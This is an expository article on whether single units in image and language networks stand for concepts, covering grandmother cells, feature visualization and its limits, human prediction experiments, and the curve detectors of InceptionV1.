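# Do single neurons stand for concepts? Feature detectors and feature hierarchies in image and language networks

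## What a hidden unit computes, and what it would mean for it to stand for a concept

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many units, also called neurons, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. Training changes the strengths of the connections between units so that the network makes fewer errors. What each unit responds to is a by-product of this process, not something a designer chose. Yet some units in trained networks respond to things that people have words for. Image networks contain units for edges, curves, fur, wheels and dog heads, and language models contain units that are active for one language, one word or a favourable tone.

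Researchers disagree about what such units represent. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons, mostly in one image network. In *Zoom In*, they concluded that a typical neuron responds to some property a person can understand, and that the connections between neurons form readable algorithms. Freiesleben (2023) reviewed much of the same evidence in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* and concluded that networks may well learn human concepts but probably do not store them in single units.

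### A weighted sum and a nonlinearity

Units in the layers between input and output are hidden units. Each one takes the numbers x₁ to xₙ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b (the bias), and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for f is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activity in an earlier unit pushes this unit's activation up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative.

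Suppose a unit has three inputs, the brightness of three neighbouring pixels, with weights −1, 2 and −1 and no bias. A bright middle pixel between two dark ones gives a total of 2. Three bright pixels give 0, and a single bright pixel on the left gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The unit is a small detector of thin bright lines. Training finds such weights by trial and correction, and anyone who wants to know what the unit detects has to work it out afterwards.

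The nonlinearity makes depth useful. Without it, a unit in any later layer would only compute a weighted sum of the network's inputs, which a first-layer unit could compute directly.

### Convolution and the receptive field

A convolutional network, the classic design for images, applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The grid's outputs form a map of where the pattern it detects occurs. This map is called a channel, and in this field "unit" usually means a whole channel, which is one detector applied everywhere. In a layer with a 5×5 grid, 25 weights connect one earlier channel to one later channel, so a unit that draws on 64 earlier channels has 1,600 weights. Olah and colleagues read these grids almost as pictures, since each shows the positions where an earlier feature excites or inhibits the later unit.

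A unit's activation at one position depends only on a limited patch of the image, its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width in pixels as

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

where k is the width of each layer's grid and s its stride, the number of positions the grid moves at each step. Three layers with grids three wide and a stride of one give a receptive field of 7 pixels. If the first layer moves two pixels at a time instead, the field grows to 11, because every later layer then covers twice the ground. Over a whole network the growth is large. The final layer of AlexNet, an early and influential image network, has a receptive field of 195 pixels, and that of Inception-ResNet-v2, from 2016, has one of 3,039, far more than the width of the images it usually receives.

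These figures are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the unit than pixels at the edge, and Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the pixels' influence follows a bell-shaped curve and is significant in only a fraction of the theoretical field. A late unit can therefore respond to a whole dog's head, which would not fit into an early unit's window, but it may still respond only to a small patch of fur.

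### Transformers and their running sum

Language models mostly use another design, the transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this list as a running sum, the residual stream: it starts as an encoding of the token itself, and every layer adds its own output to it. Two types of layer alternate. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. Feed-forward layers, known as MLP layers (for multilayer perceptron), work on each token separately, in two steps:

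h = f(W_in x), then x becomes x + W_out h

Here x is the stream, W_in and W_out are tables of weights, and the entries of h are the activations of the MLP neurons. Each neuron has one set of weights that determines when it is active and another that determines what it adds to the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

The neurons are a more natural place to look for concepts than the stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the coordinates of the stream, adjust every table of weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour, so there is no particular reason for a single coordinate to mean anything. In the MLP, f acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation at that point would change the result. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons during training, though it is not guaranteed.

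### From cat cortex to the Jennifer Aniston neuron

The idea that one cell might stand for one thing comes from the study of the brain. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while shining spots and slits of light onto the retina. For each cell they mapped the receptive field, the area where light changed the cell's firing. Most fields had some regions where light raised the firing rate and others where light suppressed it. One cell fired strongly when a narrow vertical slit lay over the excitatory strip at the centre of its field, but did not respond when the slit was horizontal or when a large spot covered the whole field. Hubel and Wiesel explained this by adding the effects of light on the different regions. The vertical slit lit only the excitatory strip, while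 the horizontal one lit a little of the strip and more of the inhibitory flanks. The three-pixel unit with weights −1, 2 and −1 works in the same way.

*Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex* (1962) and a sequel three years later developed the picture into a hierarchy, in which cells at each stage respond to more specific shapes and depend less on exactly where the shape appears. How far the hierarchy extended was an open question, and in 1967 the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed that it ends in "gnostic" neurons for particular faces, hands or places. Their popular name, "grandmother cells", comes from a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin of MIT told students around 1969, which Gross (2002) reprints in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*. In the tale, a neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother,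 however she appears, and destroys them in a patient. The patient still remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays but not who cooked them, and the surgeon moves on to grandmother cells.

Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, turned the hierarchy into a working computer model. Its "S-cells" detect a pattern, with the same weights repeated across all positions. Its "C-cells" respond when at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood responds, so a slight shift of the pattern makes no difference. Fukushima stacked several such pairs of layers, until each cell in the last layer covered the entire input. After the network had repeatedly seen a set of unlabelled patterns, each pattern activated exactly one cell in the last layer, and that cell responded to no other pattern. A diagram in the paper puts the "grandmother cell" at the corresponding point in the brain. Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer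 Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, trace modern convolutional networks back through this model. But Fukushima's learning rule partly built in the match between cells and patterns, because it made cells compete for each pattern and kept two groups of cells from learning the same one. Modern training has no such rule and only reduces the network's errors.

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded 993 units in eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. Each unit was one neuron or a small cluster that the electrode could not separate. Of these units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object. One neuron fired in response to all seven photographs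 of the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own, and barely or not at all to the rest of the 87 pictures. Another responded to photographs and a drawing of the actress Halle Berry, to pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and to her written name, which shares no visual features with her face.

These neurons soon became the standard example of grandmother cells, but Quian Quiroga and colleagues had declined to call them that. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. If each neuron responded to only one of the many thousands of concepts a patient might recognise, about ninety pictures would be very unlikely to include it, so each neuron probably responds to more than the session revealed. According to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred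 with Aniston in *Friends*. More recently, *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* reports 314 units that responded to exactly one of the pictures shown, and 86 of these units also responded to the matching written name. Newer recordings like these still test only the pictures that the experimenters chose, so the units may also respond to others.

### Local and distributed codes

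In a local code, one unit stands for one concept. A grandmother unit, for example, is active when the grandmother is present and silent otherwise. In a distributed code, a pattern across many units represents the concept, and none of those units is specific to it. Gross gives the example of cells that respond in differing degrees to wrinkles, to white hair or to several old women, so that only the whole pattern identifies one grandmother. Ten units that are either on or off can represent ten things in a local code, but a distributed code can use all 1,024 patterns they form. However, observing only one unit in a distributed code reveals little about which concept is represented.

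Many cases lie in between. A brain or a network may have several copies of the same detector, which is still a local code, but a redundant one. Or a few units out of many may respond to each concept, with some overlap. Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded roughly this about the neurons they recorded. They called the code sparse and explicit, because a handful of cells would in principle be enough to tell who is in the picture.

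The contrast can be stated more exactly for artificial networks, where Olah and colleagues identify a feature (a property of the input that the network represents) with a direction (a weighted combination of the units in a layer). A single unit is the simplest direction, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others. Because the next layer computes weighted sums, it can use a feature spread across fifty units as readily as one in a single unit. A local code therefore makes the network easier to study but isn't necessary for it to work.

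### Two conditions for representing a concept

Freiesleben puts the question in a form that experiments can answer. A concept does two things: it separates the cases it applies to from those it does not, and it enables whoever has it to perform certain tasks, as a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never seen. A part of a model represents a concept, on this account, if it meets two conditions:

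- **Coactivation.** The part is active when the input is an instance of the concept.
- **Functional role.** Removing or changing the part removes or changes the role of the concept in the model's output.

A unit that stands for addition would have to be active whenever the network adds, and removing it would have to make the network fail at sums it could solve before.

Most claims about concept units begin with coactivation, which is easy to observe but weak evidence by itself, partly because properties occur together. A unit that is active on every photograph of a dog may be responding to fur, and Olah and colleagues note that a fur detector and a dog-body detector could be highly correlated and still be importantly different features. Coactivation also depends only on what goes into a unit, not on how the unit affects the network's output. If all the weights leading out of a unit were zero,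 its activation could follow the presence of whiskers perfectly, but removing it would not change the network's answers.

Lettvin's surgeon tested both conditions, first coactivation, by recording from the cells, and then functional role, by destroying them. The recordings from epilepsy patients test only coactivation. On functional role, *Grandmother cells* (2016) found no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise only one highly familiar object, and takes this as a sign that such cells do not have the causal role the theory gives them. Gross's observation that there might be many identical grandmother cells weakens this argument. Losing one or two would then not abolish the percept, and a stroke or a tumour is unlikely to remove all of them and nothing else.

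An artificial network allows a cleaner experiment. A researcher can ablate any unit, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average, and run the same inputs again. Copies are still a problem, though. If ablating one unit changes nothing, the unit may have been idle, or other units may have carried the same information, and the researcher can only tell which by ablating the whole group. The damage also has to be specific to a concept, because if the network gets worse at everything, the unit mattered, but not for any concept in particular.

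### Two meanings of compression

When people say that a network compresses its input, they often mean one of two things. One is that it discards detail. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and a late unit may reduce them to one. Photographs with the same weighted sum produce the same activation, and a ReLU also outputs zero for all those with negative sums. This is useful when photographs with the same activation have something important in common, as when Fukushima's C-cells ignore a pattern's exact position. The review *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* describes human concept cells as similarly responding to who or what is present and disregarding the details of the picture. It adds that they do so as members of larger assemblies, so a brain can discard detail without representing the result in a single cell.

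The other meaning is packing many features into few units. A layer can hold more features than it has units if the features lie along overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. Transformers clearly need this, because by Elhage and colleagues' count, halfway through a 50-layer model the MLP neurons that have already added to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

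A single number could stand for "cat" only if the unit discarded other detail, but packing makes it less likely that the number stands for cats alone. Both can occur in the same unit. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its activation leaves out nearly everything else about the photograph, yet an observer still can't tell from it whether the photograph contains a cat.

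## How researchers find out what an image unit responds to, and how far the pictures can be trusted

To find out what an image unit responds to, researchers can look for photographs that activate it strongly, compute an artificial image that does so, or draw simple shapes and measure the response to each. All of these methods test Freiesleben's coactivation condition, not functional role. Most of the work uses InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs from the ImageNet collection.

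### Photographs that activate a unit most

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network, record the unit's activation for each one, and look at the photographs that activate it most. For a whole channel, the activation can be averaged over all positions.

The search shows how the unit behaves on real inputs, and a researcher can read further down the list to see what activates it moderately or weakly. It doesn't show which part of a photograph matters. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied a unit whose top photographs included many clocks. The unit responds to the clocks' curved edges, but someone who saw only these photographs might call it a clock detector. A search also covers only the images in the collection.

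### Feature visualization

Feature visualization creates an image for the unit instead of finding one. If a(x) is the unit's activation for an image x, the aim is the image for which a(x) is largest:

x* = arg max a(x)

The network's weights stay fixed and only the pixels change. The procedure starts from random noise and computes the gradient, which is how much the activation would rise or fall if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats:

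x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the size of the step. For the three-pixel line detector with weights −1, 2 and −1, the gradient is those three weights whenever the unit is active. Each step therefore brightens the middle pixel and darkens its neighbours, producing a thin bright line. In a deep network, however, the procedure finds only a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes. No small change to the image would activate the unit more, but a very different image might.

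The bare procedure also produces images that look like nothing. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, found that they fill up with fine noise to which the network responds strongly. They relate this noise to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered in ways that people barely notice but that change a network's output. Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a penalty or constraint that keeps the image more natural. With a penalty R and a weight λ, the objective becomes

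x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

One kind of regularizer penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurs the image at every step. This suppresses noise, but also real edges. Another kind shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small movements build up. A third searches only among images that a generative model trained on real photographs can produce. The resulting images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator.

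For most of their images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 optimization steps, randomly shifting the image by up to 16 pixels, rotating it by up to 5 degrees and resizing it by up to 5%. They adjusted the waves of different widths that add up to the image, rather than single pixels, and scaled them so that fine patterns grew more slowly.

The main advantage of a visualization over photographs is that it contains mostly what raises the unit's activation. For example, a visualization of a curve unit can show curves without showing a clock. A single visualization can still mislead. One unit's visualization looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then added a diversity term, which favours sets of images that differ from one another, and got some images without eyes and one with upward curves. The unit responded mostly to the texture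 of fur, and the photographs that activated it most included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. However, the diversity term can also add unrelated details just to make the images differ.

A visualization also shows only what activates a unit most strongly, often more strongly than any photograph does. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to a model that predicts human brain activity from images. For a face-responsive brain region, the computed images raised the predicted activity about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. They call such images super-stimuli.

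### Synthetic stimuli and tuning curves

Testing with drawn stimuli comes from neuroscience, where Hubel and Wiesel's slits of light are an early example. A researcher draws a series of images that differ in one property, such as the angle of a line, and plots the unit's activation against that property to get a tuning curve. Cammarata and colleagues tested ten units in one layer of InceptionV1 with drawn curves of varying orientation and curvature. Each unit responded most to one orientation and gradually less as the curve turned away from it. The drawings raised activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs.

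A tuning curve can show that a particular property affects the response, because nothing else changes from one drawing to the next. It also covers the weak and medium responses that a visualization leaves out. But the researcher must already have a guess about which property to vary and be able to draw it, which is easy for a curve but hard for a dog's head. A curve on a plain background is also very unlike a photograph, so the result may not hold in a cluttered scene. Even among the drawings, barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed the response by several standard deviations.

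### Testing whether people can predict a unit's response

Pictures from a search or a visualization often look convincing, but people may not learn much about the unit from them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured this with a prediction task. In each trial, a participant saw one photograph that activates a given unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to pick the strongly activating one. In two conditions, the screen also showed nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones. These were feature visualizations in one condition and photographs in the other. A third condition had no reference images.

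Ten participants, all familiar with convolutional networks, judged 45 units. They chose correctly in 82% of trials with visualizations and 92% with photographs. With neither, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with visualizations. So the visualizations helped, but the photographs, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline, helped more. This was true even for units picked for their clear visualizations, and a second experiment with 23 people found the same advantage among both experts and lay people.

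The task favours photographs in one respect, because the two images participants chose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues answer that people usually explain a unit to understand how it behaves on natural images. A more serious objection is that the task never requires people to separate what causes a unit to respond from what only correlates with its response, which visualizations are supposed to help with. A participant who mistook a curve unit for a clock detector would still correctly pick the photograph of the clock.

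Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that requires participants to know which part of a photograph matters to a unit. They took a photograph that activates the unit strongly and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square to make the activation as low as possible and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation.

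The results came from 250 online participants, 50 per condition. They were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with visualizations. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch all gave 66 to 67%. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have given 63% without any reference images. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online participants. Visualizations thus had no advantage over the other reference images, even on a task that should have suited them. However, the squares were 90 pixels wide, which may be too coarse to distinguish an eye from the face around it.

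### Do larger models have clearer units?

InceptionV1 is a small, old network. A larger one has more units, so more of its features might each have their own unit, which would make the units easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by repeating Borowski's task with nine models. The smallest, GoogLeNet, had 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the largest had 89 million. Some were trained on about one million images and others on 400 million.

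More than 1,900 online participants gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units. For every model, they were right about 80% of the time with photographs as references, and visualizations were less helpful. Participants were no more accurate for models that were larger, had larger training sets or classified images better. They were slightly less accurate for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet.

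The researchers then made the task a little harder for two of the models. Participants saw the same reference images but chose between photographs from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and almost to chance when they were visualizations. People had learned to recognise what activates a unit most, but this helped them much less with photographs only slightly further down the range.

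More recent work suggests that the average over randomly chosen units may hide a change with model size. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, studied vision models of up to 5 billion parameters and looked for neurons with a close match in an independently trained model. These shared neurons respond more selectively in larger models, but their number grows only as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the neurons multiplies the shared ones by only about 1.4 to 1.6, so a random sample from a larger model contains a smaller proportion of them. The 2023 study also measured how predictable units are to people, which is different from selectivity.

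### When a visualization and a unit's behaviour come apart

The experiments with participants measured how much people learn from visualizations. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied the networks themselves to see whether a visualization reflects how a unit processes photographs at all.

Geirhos and colleagues began by altering networks so that a unit's visualization did not show what the unit responds to in photographs. For example, a network might have one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to doughnuts. The researchers add a small classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for visualizations, which are easy to tell apart because a visualization starts as noise and never looks much like a photograph. Two further units pass the feather signal and the doughnut signal to a final unit. When the input is a photograph, the classifier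 pushes the total in the doughnut path below zero, so the ReLU there outputs zero and only the feather signal gets through. During visualization the classifier blocks the feather path instead, so the final unit detects feathers in photographs but its visualization shows a doughnut.

By adding a copy of this circuit to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, the researchers could rearrange the layer's visualizations as they liked, and a variant of the circuit produced the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Another alteration, which needs no classifier, adds units that output zero for photographs and become active only at the extreme activations that visualizations reach. In ResNet-50, another image-classification network, this made the visualizations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. *Manipulating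 Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes another method, which retrains a network to change one unit's visualization while largely preserving its other activations.

Such tricks require access to the network and a motive, such as a company's wish to hide something from an auditor. Geirhos and colleagues accepted that this may rarely be plausible, and also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. They used the units in its last layer because each one stands for a known class. If the visualization for "cat" reflects how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in the earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity in each layer with a rank correlation, scaled so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as two photographs of different classes.

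Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored close to 0, meaning that a cat visualization was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. Similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since an image can show a cat in unnatural colours, but Geirhos and colleagues argue that the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects, should respond similarly to visualizations and photographs. Their test covers only visualizations of whole classes. The visualization of a curve unit passes through only a few layers before reaching the unit, so the mismatch may be smaller for such units.

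Their last argument is mathematical. Even a perfect visualization reveals only where a function f has its maximum and minimum, and the values at those two points. Someone who wants to predict f(x) for another image x can always guess halfway between these values, and the error will be at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of predicting a unit's response from its visualization can guarantee a smaller error. For any unit f, there is another possible unit f′ with the same maximum and minimum for which the prediction is at least this far off on some image. Visualizations can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x), the unit's response to an image x, is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees require strong additional knowledge about f, for instance that it is constant or is a straight line with a single input.

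The theorem describes the worst case, and the units that training produces may not be like that. In practice, Borowski and colleagues found 82% accuracy with visualizations, which is well above chance. But a visualization doesn't show whether the unit behaves the same way on other images, so researchers have to check that separately.

### The case for combining methods

Defenders of visualization largely agree. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that visualization alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding. Cammarata and colleagues raised the problem of super-stimuli before *Don't trust your eyes* appeared, and said there was no substitute for looking at how a unit responds to photographs in a dataset.

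Their case rests on agreement between methods with different weaknesses. The photographs that activated their curve unit most strongly might have suggested that it responds to clocks, but its visualizations showed curves without clocks. The visualizations might not have shown what the unit does at lower activations, but photographs from across the range and drawn curves did. It is unlikely that all these methods would indicate curves by mistake. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend combining visualizations with other methods, and using visualizations to explore what a unit might do rather than to confirm it. They add that someone could manipulate the evidence from photographs too.

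Researchers disagree more about how much checking is enough. Cammarata and colleagues worked for months on their curve units, but maintain that a visualization and some photographs from the dataset, which take seconds to look up, together give strong evidence of what a unit does. The human experiments are evidence against this shortcut when all the photographs are among those that activate the unit most. Participants who had studied either visualizations or photographs did much worse on slightly less extreme photographs, and in the 2021 occlusion task a mixture of the two helped no more than either one alone.

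### Visualizations closer to natural images

Another response is to make better pictures. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) collects image patches that strongly activate the unit and records how the activations in earlier layers are distributed for these patches. It then adjusts a new image until its activations have a similar distribution, instead of maximising the unit's activation. This discourages pictures crowded with repeated eyes, which would contain far more high activations than a real photograph. The method also weights each earlier activation by how much it contributes to the unit. Otherwise the picture for a beak detector might include grass, because many photographs of birds do.

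In their comparisons, which included a user study, the results were easier to understand than those of older methods. But the method starts from patches that activate the unit strongly, so its pictures are not independent of the dataset. Agreement between a picture and the top photographs is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for an ordinary visualization.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step they push the picture slightly towards a higher activation. The aim is to draw images with probability

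q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the probability of x as a natural image, s(x) is the activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at zero the generator produces ordinary pictures, and larger values favour images that activate the feature more.

They tested the method on DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder rather than single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Four people rated sets of images for 100 features from 1 to 4 on how clearly each set showed a shared concept. The new images averaged 2.92, compared with 1.92 for images from a recent version of activation maximization and 1.95 for images from a diffusion model steered by text prompts.

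A high rating means that people saw a common theme, which is easier than predicting the feature's activation on new photographs, as Borowski's participants had to do. Görgün and colleagues also object to generators in general, because a viewer can't tell the generator's contribution from the network's. Zhou and colleagues concede that a preference for natural-looking images may leave out unnatural patterns that the model does respond to.

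## Curve detectors: the most closely examined case

Curve detectors are units that respond to curved lines and edges in a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues chose them as a test case because they fall between units that most researchers accept, such as edge detectors, and units that many doubt, such as ear or face detectors. Curves are also easy to draw, and the units are only a few layers from the input, so researchers can trace their connections back to the pixels. If the evidence for curve detectors were weak, there would be little reason to trust similar evidence for dog-head detectors.

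### Ten units that share the orientations

The best-studied curve detectors are ten units in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Unlike a straight line, a curve looks different after half a turn, so the orientations of curves cover a full 360 degrees. Each unit is inactive at about 90% of image positions.

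The ten units leave two wide gaps in the range of orientations. Other units in the layer, which *Zoom In* calls double curve detectors, respond to curves in two different orientations and partly fill these gaps.

The units also have some less expected preferences. They respond more strongly when the two sides of a curve differ in colour, and slightly more when short lines meet the curve at right angles, as on wheels and clock faces. The team suggested several explanations for the second preference but did not clearly favour any of them. Curves in photographs often have such lines, the preference may help later units detect fur, or it may be a side effect of a convenient way to build a curve detector.

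Layer mixed3b is the third of four consecutive layers with curve units. In the two layers before it, curve units also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, but in mixed3b they no longer do. In the layer after it, curve units start to become object detectors. One unit in that later layer seemed to respond to upward-facing curves and, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The team concedes that whether to call such a unit a curve detector or a tilted-circle detector is a matter of judgement.

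### Four claims and seven arguments

Saying that a unit detects curves can mean several things, and the team separated four claims. Causality means that the curve itself activates the unit, not something that often accompanies curves. Generality means that the unit responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their radius, colour, brightness or texture. Purity means that the unit does not also respond to something unrelated. Family means that the units together cover all orientations.

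Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these units are curve detectors:

1. Images computed to activate a unit as strongly as possible show curves.
2. Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain less perfect or slightly turned curves.
3. Drawn curves activate the units near the expected orientation, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
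4. When a photograph that activates one unit turns, that unit gradually falls silent and the unit for the next orientation becomes active.
5. The weights leading into a unit form a readable procedure for detecting curves.
6. Later units that draw on the curve units respond to things that involve curves, such as circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. A network with weights set by hand according to this procedure behaves much like the original.

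The first argument mainly supports causality, the third generality, and the fourth family. Purity is harder to establish because it requires ruling out other stimuli. Feature visualization produced only curves, even with a diversity term, so a unit is unlikely to respond about equally to something else. The weights into the units also show no sign of a second cause of activation, although many of the smaller weights have no known role. Olah and colleagues don't rule out another stimulus, but conclude that it must be rare or cause weaker activations.

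Only the sixth argument bears directly on Freiesleben's functional role condition. It shows that later units receive the curve signal through sensible weights, but examining weights is a less direct test than removing the curve units and measuring what the network can no longer do.

### Testing one unit

The team focused its most laborious tests on unit 379 of mixed3b (3b:379), the unit whose top photographs included many clocks. Its weighted sum, before the ReLU, averages about −200 and is above zero in about 11% of cases. Above zero, higher activations become exponentially rarer.

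The team sampled photographs from across this range. Those with the highest activations had curves like the one in the unit's visualization. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation. Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines or images without arcs, and the most negative totals came from curves turned more than 45 degrees away. The unit's total therefore varies between photographs even where the ReLU outputs zero for all of them.

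To find out which part of a photograph mattered, the researchers multiplied each earlier unit's activation by its weight, which gives that unit's exact share of the total. They turned these contributions into pictures, which showed curves. These pictures are better evidence against the clock explanation than the photographs alone, because a clock contains many things besides curves.

Nick Cammarata, a member of the team, then sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way, without seeing the unit's activations. His labels corresponded well to different levels of activation. But many images that activated the unit were ones he had not labelled as curves or imperfect curves. Pictures of the contributions revealed faint curves in many of these, which he had missed, partly because hours of looking at curves had given him afterimages.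 The team suggests that the unit is better than a person at finding such curves. This may be true, but the researchers found the faint curves only after they knew that the unit had responded, and only one person labelled the images.

Weak activations are a more serious problem for purity. When 3b:379 is active, it is usually only weakly active, and strong activations are too rare to see on an ordinary plot of the distribution. According to the hand labels, most curves were in images that activated the unit weakly or not at all, because there are so many of those images. The team attributes this at least partly to labelling errors, which have a large effect when real curves are rare. For the same reason, the team did not calculate what proportion of all curves the unit detects.

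Instead, it weighted each image by its activation, so ninety-nine images with an activation of 1 count as much as one image with an activation of 99. This roughly reflects how much each group contributes to what later layers receive. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's expected activation. The team calls the measure conservative and attributes the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Still, almost half of the signal came from images that a person had not labelled as showing the right kind of curve, so the case for purity depends on that explanation.

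Drawn stimuli gave cleaner results than photographs and raised activation far above its average for them. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. A tightly curved arc activates a unit over a wider range of orientations than a flatter one, since the arc itself contains more orientations. Straight edges cause a partial response within a narrow band of angles, as one would expect if the unit responds to an edge as it would to a curve with a very large radius. To check whether any shape with the right slopes would activate the units, the team drew angles and rounded them off step by step. Rounder corners produced stronger maximum responses. Filling in the shapes or changing their colour made little difference.

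The team nevertheless calls the units fragile, because barely visible changes to the drawings could sharply alter their response. It notes the same problem in edge detectors in the network's second layer. It expects that someone free to alter every pixel, rather than just a drawing's angle and curvature, could find worse cases. The units therefore respond to curves across ordinary variations, but not to every image that looks like a curve to a person.

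### How the network computes a curve

Behaviour alone can't show how a unit reaches its response. *Zoom In* outlines the circuit behind the curve units, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced it in detail in *Curve Circuits*. Units in the earliest layers detect small oriented stripes and edges. Later units combine these into rough line detectors, and then into clearer line detectors and early curve detectors. The units in mixed3b combine these into full curve detectors.

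The last step is visible in the 5×5 grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a full one in the same orientation. The positive weights lie along a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The full detector is thus most active when short pieces of curve occur all along its preferred curve, each tangent to it. If the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the full detector's, the weights are strongest on the side of the curve that better matches the early detector's orientation.

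Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. To see what this inhibition does, suppose a simplified full detector for arches takes input from five positions along an arch. It adds 1 for each position with an arch-like piece, subtracts 1 for each with a bowl-like piece, and has a bias of −3. A complete arch gives 5 − 3 = 2. A fragment that covers two positions gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into zero. A wavy texture with both kinds of piece at every position gives 5 − 5 − 3 = −3, so the output is also zero. Without the inhibition, the texture would activate the detector as strongly as the arch does.

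*Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* argues that explanations which build a curve from line segments, and an eye from curves, are incomplete because they leave out inhibition. About half of the learned weights in a typical network are negative. The objection is fair against the short version of the explanation, in which each feature is the sum of its parts, but it applies less to the full account of the curve circuit, which includes inhibition from opposed orientations.

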